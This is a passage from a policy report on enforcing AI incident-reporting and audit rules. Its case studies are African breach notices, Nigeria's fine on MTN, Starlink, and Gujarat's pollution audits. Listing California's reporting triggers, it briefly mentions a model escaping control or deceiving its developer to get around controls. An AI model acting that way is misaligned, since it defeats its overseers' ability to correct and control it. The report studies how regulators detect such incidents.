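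Most of the gain was in reports of minor reactions, which nearly doubled. Reports of serious reactions rose by an estimated 22%, but the results were also consistent with a small fall or a rise of more than three-quarters. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers report serious reactions whatever the method, although 56% of the facilities reported nothing during a typical follow-up of three years. Many of the serious reports also lacked basic details, such as when the reaction began or when the patient first took the medicine, which made it hard to judge the cause.

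Other trials had similar results. An educational programme in Spain doubled reporting, and reminders in Sweden raised it by half. A trial in Laos found a tenfold increase from an app, but it compared only two hospitals for four months. Kiguba and colleagues list poor feedback among the reasons health workers don't report, though their own trial did not test better feedback. An AI regulator could copy the training and the app cheaply, but it would have more trouble finding similar reporters. Those who report drug reactions are mostly nurses and doctors with no financial stake in the medicine, whereas AI laws mostly rely on reports from the company that built the product.

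### South Africa's flood of breach notices

Data breach laws also require organisations to report on themselves. South Africa's data protection authority, the Information Regulator, says in its *Fact Sheet on Handling of Security Compromises* (2025) that organisations must report every breach, including those they consider low-risk. From 1 April 2025 they had to report through an online portal instead of by email, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2025).

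| Financial year (from April) | Notices | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25, before the portal was compulsory | 2,374 | 198 |
| 2025/26 | 3,219 | 268 |
| 2026/27, to 31 August | more than 1,220 | about 244 |

The first total comes from ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) gives only 1,727 for the same year, perhaps because officials drafted it before the year ended. The second total comes from *Rising cyber breaches put millions at risk* (Nkonki and Da Costa, 2026), and the third from Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026).

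Notices rose by 36% in the portal's first year and then fell slightly. An easier form could well produce a single jump, but so could more breaches that year or more publicity about the duty to report. South Africa introduced the portal everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group like the one in Uganda. The regulator also believes that some organisations still don't report.

South Africa's regulator received about 13 breach notices every working day in 2025/26. An authority with 14 staff, the African median in 2018, would have received nearly one per employee per day. The South African regulator copes by sorting notices by risk. It rated 2,595 of the 3,219 notices (81%) as low-risk, to be investigated only if a trend emerged, which left 624. In March 2026 it had open 35 assessments begun on its own initiative and 10 investigations that began with complaints, according to Lifestyle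 and Tech's *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends* (2026). A surge of breach notices had prompted some of the 35 assessments. Even if notices had prompted all of them, that would be about one assessment for every 18 of the 624 remaining notices. The share over a full year could be higher, since the 35 were only the assessments open at one time.

A few of these cases lead to action by the regulator. After a ransomware attack on the South African Bureau of Standards in 2024, the regulator found that the bureau had not fixed weaknesses it knew about, and ordered it to improve within 90 days. The regulator cannot fine an organisation that obeys such an order in time, according to Moonstone.

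Financial companies sent 1,858 of the notices in 2025/26, or 58%. They may suffer more breaches than other organisations, but they also have compliance departments and supervisors who can take away their licences. A low count from another sector may therefore mean only that organisations there report few of their breaches.

Few other African authorities publish comparable figures. In March 2025, Angola's government was still only proposing a 72-hour deadline for breach notices. South Africa has one of the continent's better-established regulators, so breach reporting probably works better there than in most African countries.

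### Who must report an AI incident

The European Union's AI Act imposes two main reporting duties. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that decides who gets a loan, must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. A 2026 amendment lets some providers of high-risk systems report to that office directly.

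California's law covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, a crime or cyberattack by the model, or its escape from control
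- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's law uses the same list, and its final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that an earlier draft tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

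| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Fine |
| EU, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Fine |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

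California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. New York also charges large developers for the cost of the office that supervises them. A poorer country might want to do the same, but it would first need a way to make foreign developers pay.

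In the twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer that Schwab and colleagues studied, no provider outside the EU had a binding duty to report a serious incident. They checked each reporting rule for a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions they found, 19 stated no consequence, and only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those were European, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with generative AI to another part of the state within 72 hours.

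Eight of the twenty, including Nigeria, South Africa, Peru and Chile, had no reporting duty. Kenya has promised a reporting channel but not built one. India has a binding rule, but it applies only to online intermediaries, which must report certain illegal material or risk losing their legal protection. South Korea's voluntary financial guidelines ask banks and other financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about any actual or potential AI incident that could spread through the financial system.

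A regulator enforcing a duty with no stated deadline would first have to prove what a reasonable delay was. Schwab and colleagues argue that such a duty can never be breached, but this goes too far, since a court can decide that a delay of six months was undue.

### Incidents that the definitions miss

An otherwise complete reporting duty still fails if its trigger misses important incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases, from cyber-espionage to a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users. The sample is small, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently, but the exercise exposed four weaknesses that the EU and Californian laws share to varying degrees.

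Most triggers apply only after harm occurs, but a developer may see its model help someone try to build a weapon and never learn whether anyone built it. Of California's four triggers, only deception by the model applies before anyone is hurt. The trigger for stolen weights is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest, because the reporting duty requires death or injury. The version they quote, which includes property damage, comes from the part of the law that protects whistleblowers.

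The laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might count as a moderate harm, and neither law has a provision for adding them up. EU rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

Some reporting thresholds are hard to apply. A software company can't easily tell whether its product has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is easy to apply but excludes almost all smaller incidents.

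The last weakness is that some harms do not occur as a single event that can be reported. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track such figures continuously and report unusual rises, as banks do with fraud losses. But only the developers have the data, so a regulator in a small country could not check the baseline.

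### A loan system in Accra

Suppose a bank in Accra manages its small loans with a system that a German company built on an American frontier developer's model. An update makes the system misread mobile-money repayments. Over three weeks it wrongly declares 4,000 market traders in default, cancels their credit and seizes the savings they had pledged. The traders lose $6 million in total, and some go out of business.

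The traders notice first, but each sees only one loan, and most will blame a clerk. Branch staff hear the complaints. Head office sees defaults rise and may attribute the rise to a bad season. The German company finds out if the bank complains, and the American developer may see only ordinary requests. The developer knows least in this case, which is the reverse of the "detection asymmetry" that worries Gomez and colleagues, in which developers can see dangers that nobody else can.

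Under the EU's high-risk rules, losses on this scale would probably count as serious harm to property. But the German company has to report to the member state where the incident happened, and this one happened in Ghana. If the bank had been in Lyon, the company would have had to notify a French authority within 15 days of learning about the incident.

The American developer might have to report the losses to the European AI Office if it learned of them and the model was at fault, because its duty to report is not expressly limited to harm in Europe. The AI Office would not be obliged to tell Ghana.

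The developer would not have to report the incident to California or New York. The $6 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. Even a $2 billion loss would not require a report, because bad lending is not one of the acts that count towards a catastrophic risk.

Ghana's promised AI office had not opened by April 2026. The country's 2012 privacy act requires notice when an unauthorised person gets hold of personal data, which did not happen here. Schwab and colleagues found the same problem wherever governments borrowed an older reporting system for AI. An AI failure may not trigger a report if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction. The Bank of Ghana, which supervises the bank, might learn of this case from complaints or an inspection.

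Suppose instead that the model had deceived its developer in a way that met the fourth American trigger, and the bank's losses were a side effect. The developer would then have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. California's officials may share such reports with the state's legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but the list does not include foreign regulators. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which the law does not define, so the Bank of Ghana could at least ask New York for the report.

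Ghana could do better by having the Bank of Ghana require every bank it licenses to report serious AI failures, much as South Korea's guidelines suggest, but with a penalty for not reporting. The banks are local companies that need the regulator's licence, and judging by the South African figures, financial companies do report when the law requires it. A licensed bank would in turn need a contract that requires the German company to explain failures. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, and this approach would not help with harm outside licensed industries.

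### Reports that punish and reports that teach

A regulator can use a report as evidence against the company that sent it or as a warning to everyone else. For punishment, someone must identify the culprit, prove the case and collect a fine, so the report only starts the seven steps of enforcement. A warning requires much less. For example, VigiBase, the WHO's database of suspected drug reactions, accepts reports without proof that the drug was the cause, and a nurse who reports a rash doesn't admit fault by doing so.

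The difference affects what companies will disclose. In the earlier example, a company facing the weak regulator would report only if disclosure cost it less than $0.6 million. Suppose disclosure costs $2 million, of which $1.5 million is penalties and lawsuits that rely on the report. If the law barred those uses of the report, the cost would fall to $0.5 million and the company would report, so the regulator would gain information without hiring an investigator.

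India's AI guidelines take this approach, proposing a national incident database in which a report carries no threat of a penalty. But a reckless company could then gain protection by confessing, while its victims lose their best evidence. A legislature could protect only the report and let victims and regulators prove the case with other evidence, though in a country with a weak regulator there may be none. That risk seems too great when identifiable people, like the traders in Accra, have been seriously harmed. Protection makes more sense for near misses, which no binding rule in Schwab and colleagues' sample covers and which companies would otherwise have strong reason to keep quiet about.

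Regulators also need to learn from incidents in other countries. Tanzania can learn from a drug reaction in Sweden because both countries send reports to the same database, but AI has no official equivalent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that in the EU, reports on AI systems and on models go to different bodies, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California and New York keep individual reports confidential. They will publish anonymised summaries once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, so a regulator in Ghana could wait many months for a warning that doesn't name the product. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage and recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, about the number of data breach notices South Africa's regulator receives in six weeks.

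## Nigeria's telecom regulator and the MTN fine

Nigeria has yet to show that it has collected its $220 million fine from Meta, but a few years earlier it collected 330 billion naira from MTN Nigeria, the largest business of the South African mobile operator MTN. The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), which licenses phone companies, fined MTN Nigeria in 2015 for leaving millions of improperly registered phone lines switched on. The subsidiary finished paying in 2019.

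### Five million lines

Since 2011 Nigerian mobile operators have had to record the name, fingerprints and photograph of anyone who uses a SIM card. The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Registration of Telephone Subscribers Regulations* set a penalty of 200,000 naira, about $1,000 in 2015, for each unregistered line that an operator activates or fails to switch off.

On 4 August 2015 the commission gave the operators seven days to switch off all badly registered lines. According to the commission's own account, reprinted in Emmanuel and Fakorede's *NCC breaks silence, defends historic N1.04 Trillion MTN fine* (2015), an audit that began on 14 August found that the other operators had complied and MTN had not. The commission also fined four operators that month, MTN 102.2 million naira and the other three a total of 18.2 million. At 200,000 naira a line, those fines covered 511 lines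 for MTN and 91 for the others, so the commission had probably counted only the lines it had come across itself. BusinessDay reports that in another round of fines, the commission counted SIM cards that people had reported or that its own staff had bought.

In September inspectors visited MTN, which by the commission's account confirmed that 5.2 million such lines were still active. The penalty per line was the same as in August, but the commission now had a full count:

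5,200,000 lines × 200,000 naira = 1.04 trillion naira

The NCC's fine was about $5.2 billion, or 129% of MTN Nigeria's revenue for the year. Uganda's regulator had recently fined MTN's business there 0.5% of annual revenue, according to Clifford Chance's *African Telecoms Client Newsletter* (2015). The NCC imposed its fine on 20 October, 77 days after the ultimatum, while Nigeria's competition commission took 38 months to fine Meta.

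MTN said it had been late in complying, since it had disconnected 5.1 million subscribers during August and September. The commission's statement gives two dates for the inspection, which could have mattered in court because MTN was switching lines off in those weeks. But MTN admitted the breach in a letter on 2 November and asked for leniency. A week later the group's chief executive resigned, as DW reported in *Nigerian executive steps down over fine* (2015).

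### From 1.04 trillion naira to 330 billion

| Date | Amount (billion naira) | Share of original fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2015, original fine | 1,040 | 100% |
| 2 December 2015, first reduction | 674 | 65% |
| 3 December 2015, corrected reduction | 780 | 75% |
| 10 June 2016, settlement | 330 | 32% |
| 24 May 2019, total paid | 330 | 32% |

The commission sent the two December figures in letters a day apart, and the second letter replaced the first, according to MTN's *Further update on the fine imposed by the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC)* (2015). MTN had until 31 December to pay, but it took the matter to the Federal High Court in Lagos. In February 2016 it agreed to drop the case and paid 50 billion naira towards a possible settlement, as MTN (2016) announced.

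The two sides settled before any judge had ruled, as Meta and the data protection commission did nine years later, but in MTN's case the state kept a large payment. MTN's *Update to Noteholders on Nigerian Fine and Withdrawal of Cautionary Announcement* (2016) lists six further instalments, the last due on 31 May 2019. MTN also promised to list its Nigerian company's shares on the local stock exchange and to follow the terms of its licence. MTN's own shares rose 18% on the day of the settlement, according to The EastAfrican's *South Africa's MTN agrees to pay reduced $1.67bn Nigeria fine* (2016), so investors had evidently expected a harsher outcome.

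MTN paid the fine in full. MTN Nigeria's *Consolidated and separate financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2019* (2020) record payments of 220 billion naira from 2016 to 2018 and 110 billion in 2019. An NCC official told ThisDay (2019) that the last instalment reached the federal government's account a week before it was due.

Nigeria therefore collected 31.7% of the original fine, compared with the 0.5% that Ireland's privacy regulator had collected over six years. The delay made the payments worth somewhat less. MTN Nigeria's stock exchange listing memorandum shows a 2015 charge of 275.1 billion naira for the fine. This is probably the present value of the instalments, which would be 26% of the original fine. The naira also fell sharply within weeks of the settlement. ITWeb calculated that this cut the South African parent's cost from 25.1 billion rand to 17.3 billion, although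 Nigeria still received the naira it had agreed to.

Even the settlement, about a third of the original fine, was far more than MTN could have gained from the breach. MTN Nigeria earned an average of 1,045 naira a month from each subscriber in 2015, so 5.2 million lines earning that average would bring in about 5.4 billion naira a month. The settlement equals five years of that revenue, while MTN had kept the lines on for only a few extra weeks. The August fine of 102.2 million naira equals about half a day of the same revenue. Under the condition for compliance, MTN had little reason to obey while the commission counted only hundreds of lines, but a very strong reason once it counted all of them.

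### Why the commission could collect

The *Nigerian Communications Act, 2003* lets the commission revoke the licence of a company that doesn't pay a fine, after giving it 60 days to comply. A company convicted of operating without a licence also forfeits its equipment. But revoking MTN's licence would have cut off about 61 million subscribers, so this threat had much the same weakness as a threat to block WhatsApp.

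The commission also had a smaller sanction that left subscribers connected. In October 2015 it stopped providing regulatory services to MTN, so the company could not get approval for new tariffs and promotions. A document seen by a Nigerian newspaper indicated that the suspension would last until MTN paid, according to ITWeb Africa's *NCC suspends all regulatory services for MTN Nigeria* (2015). The commission restored the services in March 2016, three weeks after MTN paid the first 50 billion naira, according to TechCentral's *Nigeria reinstates regulatory services to MTN* (2016). It denied any connection with the fine, according to Mohammed's *Why We Lifted Regulatory Services Ban On MTN* (2016). The timing makes the denial hard to believe, but it does not prove that the suspension made MTN pay.

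MTN also wanted radio frequencies from the commission. It had bought a smaller operator, Visafone, whose frequencies it needed for 4G, but Nairametrics reported that the commission later said the purchase did not transfer them. The commission approved the transfer in 2019, the year MTN finished paying the fine. MTN had also bid for another band in June 2016, the month of the settlement. None of these sources links the approvals to the fine, but a company waiting for a regulator's decisions has a good reason to pay its instalments on time.

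This leverage works only on a company that wants to keep its spectrum. In January 2024 Namibia's regulator cancelled the spectrum licences of UCOM, a former MTN business, over unpaid fees. UCOM still owed the regulator 19.3 million Namibian dollars (about $1 million), according to CRAN (2024), but the regulator had no spectrum left to withhold.

MTN Nigeria had more than 25,800 kilometres of fibre by the end of 2018 and had invested 864 billion naira in five years. It could not have taken much of that with it if it had left the country. It also earned 807 billion naira in Nigeria in 2015, so the state could collect the fine from local income without going to a foreign court. But local assets alone are not enough to make a company comply. The operators in Laffont's examples from Côte d'Ivoire and Tanzania also had licences and networks, and they defied their regulators for long periods. MTN's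 size also protected it. The commission gave the company's investment and large subscriber base as reasons for reducing the fine, according to Nairametrics' *NCC Explains Why MTN Fine of N1.04trn Was Reduced* (2015).

To prove a breach, the commission only had to count the lines that violated the rule, without showing that any of them had caused harm or that MTN had been careless. Counting them required access to MTN's systems, and Techpoint Africa reported the commission's complaint that MTN had kept inspectors away from its switches.

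A later dispute gives a rough test of how much the count mattered. In 2018 Nigeria's attorney general demanded 242 billion naira plus $1.3 billion from MTN Nigeria in allegedly unpaid revenue. The company had the same network, licence and customers as before, but this time there was no agreed count and no admission. MTN sued, and in January 2020 the attorney general withdrew the demand and passed the matter to the tax and customs authorities. The attorney general also could not delay MTN's tariffs, so the count may not explain the whole difference.

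Armed groups, including the Islamist insurgents Boko Haram, were using unregistered phones. President Muhammadu Buhari said in March 2016 that the government's concern was security, not money, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN fine, accountability dominate SA Nigeria talks*. That concern probably explains why the commission went from counting hundreds of lines to counting millions, and why MTN could not expect the president to overrule the commission. Nigeria's advertising council had no such backing when it lost to Facebook's local company. The security motive explains the size of the settlement less well, since the government gave up two-thirds of the fine.

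**Industry fees.** The commission charges network operators 2.5% of their net revenue under its *Annual Operating Levy Regulations, 2014*. Based on MTN Nigeria's 2019 accounts, its levy would be about 26 billion naira. In 2024 the commission's income was 195.8 billion naira (roughly $130 million), including 137.6 billion from operating levies, according to Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *How NCC Generated N195.8Bn in 2024*. That income is about 260 times the median African data protection authority's budget in 2018.

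That money pays for engineers and inspectors, which helps to explain how the commission built its case in 77 days. It explains less about why MTN paid. Fee funding also gives the commission a reason to go easy on the biggest operator, because its levy income depends on operators' revenue. The commission had no financial stake in a large fine, since the money went to the federal government.

Six factors were present at once, so we cannot tell from one example how much each mattered. Most likely, the fees and the simple rule let the commission build a solid case quickly, and MTN then paid because it expected to need the commission's approval for years to come.

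### Whether the registrations became accurate

MTN did switch the lines off, but the underlying aim of knowing who was using each phone took much longer. In December 2023 the commission was still directing operators to match SIM cards to national identity numbers, and MTN Nigeria promised in *NCC Directive on SIM Registration* (2023) to help speed up the checks. A law firm's guide, Mondaq's *SIM Registration in Nigeria*, still lists activating a SIM card before verifying its owner among the common violations.

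The regulator fined MTN for lines that were not properly registered. An operator can avoid such a fine by disconnecting the line or by letting a shopkeeper register it in somebody else's name, but only disconnecting it helps the police. To address this, a 2021 draft of the rules adds a separate penalty for failing to verify a subscriber's identity. The penalty is again 200,000 naira, which was worth about $1,000 in 2015 and about $135 in 2024.

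AI rules could run into the same problem. Heavy fines would probably make companies submit the safety reports a regulator asks for, but would not necessarily make those reports good.

### Independent telecom regulators in other countries

Economists have tested whether countries with an independent telecom regulator get better phone service. Wallsten's *An Empirical Analysis* uses data on 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatising the state phone company was associated with fewer lines per person and less capacity. Where the country also had an independent regulator, privatisation was associated with more capacity and a much smaller reduction in lines per person. Maiorano and Stern studied 30 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2004. They estimated a system of equations to separate the effect of regulation from that of a country's other institutions,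 and found that regulatory institutions increased phone subscriptions.

The evidence is mixed. Research on 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa found a pattern like Wallsten's, but other work on developing countries found that creating a separate regulator had no significant effect on fixed-line networks, or a negative one. That second body of work also found that countries with riskier institutions and tighter budgets were less likely to create a regulator at all. This makes comparisons hard to interpret, because the countries that set up regulators were probably better governed to begin with. Since the studies disagree even on the direction of the effect, no single estimate of its size is very reliable.

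These studies also measure phone lines, which are only loosely related to enforcement. Levy and Spiller were concerned about ministers breaking promises to companies. A regulator that prevents this can increase investment and still be unable to make a company pay a fine. The NCC is also an imperfect example of an independent regulator. The 2003 act tells the minister to protect its independence, but the president appoints its board, and MTN announced its settlement as one with the federal government.

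### A network in orbit

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects dishes at customers' homes to satellites that no national regulator can seize, but its Nigerian licence gave the commission some power over its prices. On 1 October 2024 Starlink raised its standard monthly price from 38,000 naira to 75,000, according to ThisDay's *NCC/Starlink Tariff Feud and Telecom Industry* (2024). A source told TechCabal (2024) that Starlink had asked for approval but did not wait for an answer. The commission told Starlink to reverse the increase, and it soon did. In *NCC Commences Pre-Enforcement Action on Starlink over Price Hike* (2024), the commission nevertheless accused Starlink of breaching the act and its licence.

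The Starlink case was a much easier test of enforcement than the MTN fine. Starlink had told every customer the new price, so the regulator did not need an inspection to find the breach, and reversing the increase only returned Starlink's revenue to the previous month's level. The case shows that a regulator can use a licence to influence a company even when most of its network is out of reach, but it does not show that Nigeria could have collected a large fine from Starlink.

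A regulator has much less leverage over Starlink where the company has no licence. Starlink sells roaming plans, so people can buy a dish in one country and carry it into another that has not approved the service, as some did in several African countries. Governments can seize the dishes, as Cameroon's ordered officials to do at its ports in 2024, but seizures hurt users more than the company, and a dish is small enough to smuggle. Starlink can locate a dish and switch it off, and in 2024 it warned roaming customers in countries where it had no licence that it would do so. A government that wants dishes switched off depends on the company's cooperation, which is easier to get if the company hopes for a licence there later.

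### A model on a foreign server

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet is harder to reach than either.

| | MTN | Starlink in Nigeria | AI model supplied from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals it needs | Licence, spectrum, tariffs | Licence, spectrum, tariffs | Usually none |
| Equipment in the country | Masts, fibre, switches | Customers' dishes | None required |
| Sanction short of a shutdown | Withhold approval for new tariffs | Withhold approval for new prices | Fine, if the company will pay it |
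| Breach that officials can count | Unregistered lines | A published price | A missing notice or late report |

The third row probably matters most. The NCC could put pressure on MTN for months without disconnecting anyone, whereas a regulator facing a remote AI provider may have to choose between a fine it can't collect and a block that punishes users. A government could require AI providers to get a licence, but in a small market many of them might not apply. A licence also gives the state little leverage until the company wants something else from it, as MTN wanted frequencies. Funding a regulator through fees has the same difficulty, because the NCC can calculate its levy only from accounts that licensed companies must submit.

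Local phone companies offer one way round this. MTN Nigeria sells data bundles for particular apps, such as YouTube, and needs the commission's approval for new tariffs. If an AI company wanted a similar bundle for its chatbot, the commission could require the company to appoint a local representative and agree to report serious incidents before approving it, if the law allowed such conditions. Without the bundle, the company would lose some customers, but the rest could still use the chatbot. Blocking a bundle would have little effect on a provider that sells mainly to businesses through its own website.

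## Auditors paid by the companies they audit: an experiment in Gujarat

When companies must hire outside auditors, the regulator doesn't have to pay for its own engineers, but an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to report that all is well. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this conflict of interest distorted pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a reform.

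### The old system

Gujarat has about 5% of India's people and produces 19% of its manufacturing output. The state's Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential, because the board's own inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the board.

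The court included safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the board every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

Low prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to carry out, but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The board did not trust the reports and hardly used them. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the board never followed them up, but the court refused.

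### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system that ran for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
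- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

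Late in the second year, the colleges' engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported that 7% were over the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without its readings seeming suspiciously low. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

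| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reporting but did not end it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The firms therefore already knew how to measure pollution, and training them would probably have changed little.

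### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 60 milligrams per litre from an average of roughly 190; the limit was 30. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

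The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They cleaned up because they were the only ones for which an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

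The board could also cut off a plant's utilities, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might change less where a regulator has no such power.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300. They call these estimates tentative because the value of cleaner water is hard to calculate.

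### What the experiment could not separate

Because every plant in the new system received all four changes, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Repeat measurements would help less if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient, and random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the work.

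There is some weaker evidence on two of the changes. Reported pollution jumped under the new system, but not the old one, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants soon after engineers checked one of their clients, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

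The researchers themselves assigned the auditors and raised the money for the fees. A government would have to give both jobs to officials, and a company might bribe them to send a lenient auditor. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers who repeated the measurements might have colluded with the auditors.

A regulator can repeat a small share of measurements and still catch an auditor who habitually falsifies readings, provided that each auditor has many clients. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at every plant, and each false reading had an independent 20% chance of being measured again, the regulator would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>15</sup>) of checking at least one of them. For an auditor of AI companies with two clients in a small country, the chance would be only 36%, and the regulator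 would have to check four out of five audits to raise it to 96%.

### More inspections

Gujarat's board could also have sent out its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this in a second experiment, which overlapped with the first (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection at a group of plants and had the board choose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others, which the researchers think was because the extra visits were badly targeted.

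When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experimental data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with the board's habit of reserving severe penalties for extreme cases, which random visits would seldom find.

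This result qualifies the advice to give weak regulators simple rules and little discretion. Gujarat's officials used their discretion well, even though they had poor information about how much each plant polluted. An AI regulator with two inspectors could similarly send them to the companies that attract the most complaints. Auditors, however, are better assigned at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

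### What AI laws say about audits

Most AI rules are less strict about independence than Gujarat's old system, which at least required an outside auditor. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only six were in binding law. Ninety of the 136 allowed self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Even the EU's AI Act does not require an outsider to take part in testing the most capable models.

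Kenya's AI bill and a Nigerian bill on the digital economy, neither of which has passed, would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Accreditation would keep out people with no relevant skills, but the firms that wrote the false reports in Gujarat were qualified and accredited. Kenya or Nigeria could also collect a fee from each audited company, pay auditors from the common fund and assign them at random, at least for companies they already license.

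An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law in the US to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in nearly every industry, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat. Regulators in other countries might rely on the audit reports, and any bias in the reports would then affect their decisions too.

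### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of AI software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor to compare its results by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

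Few employers have published anything. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every one published up to November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

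These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. In the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of the plants likewise submitted no audit in a given year, often saying that the requirement did not apply to them, and the new system did not change that.

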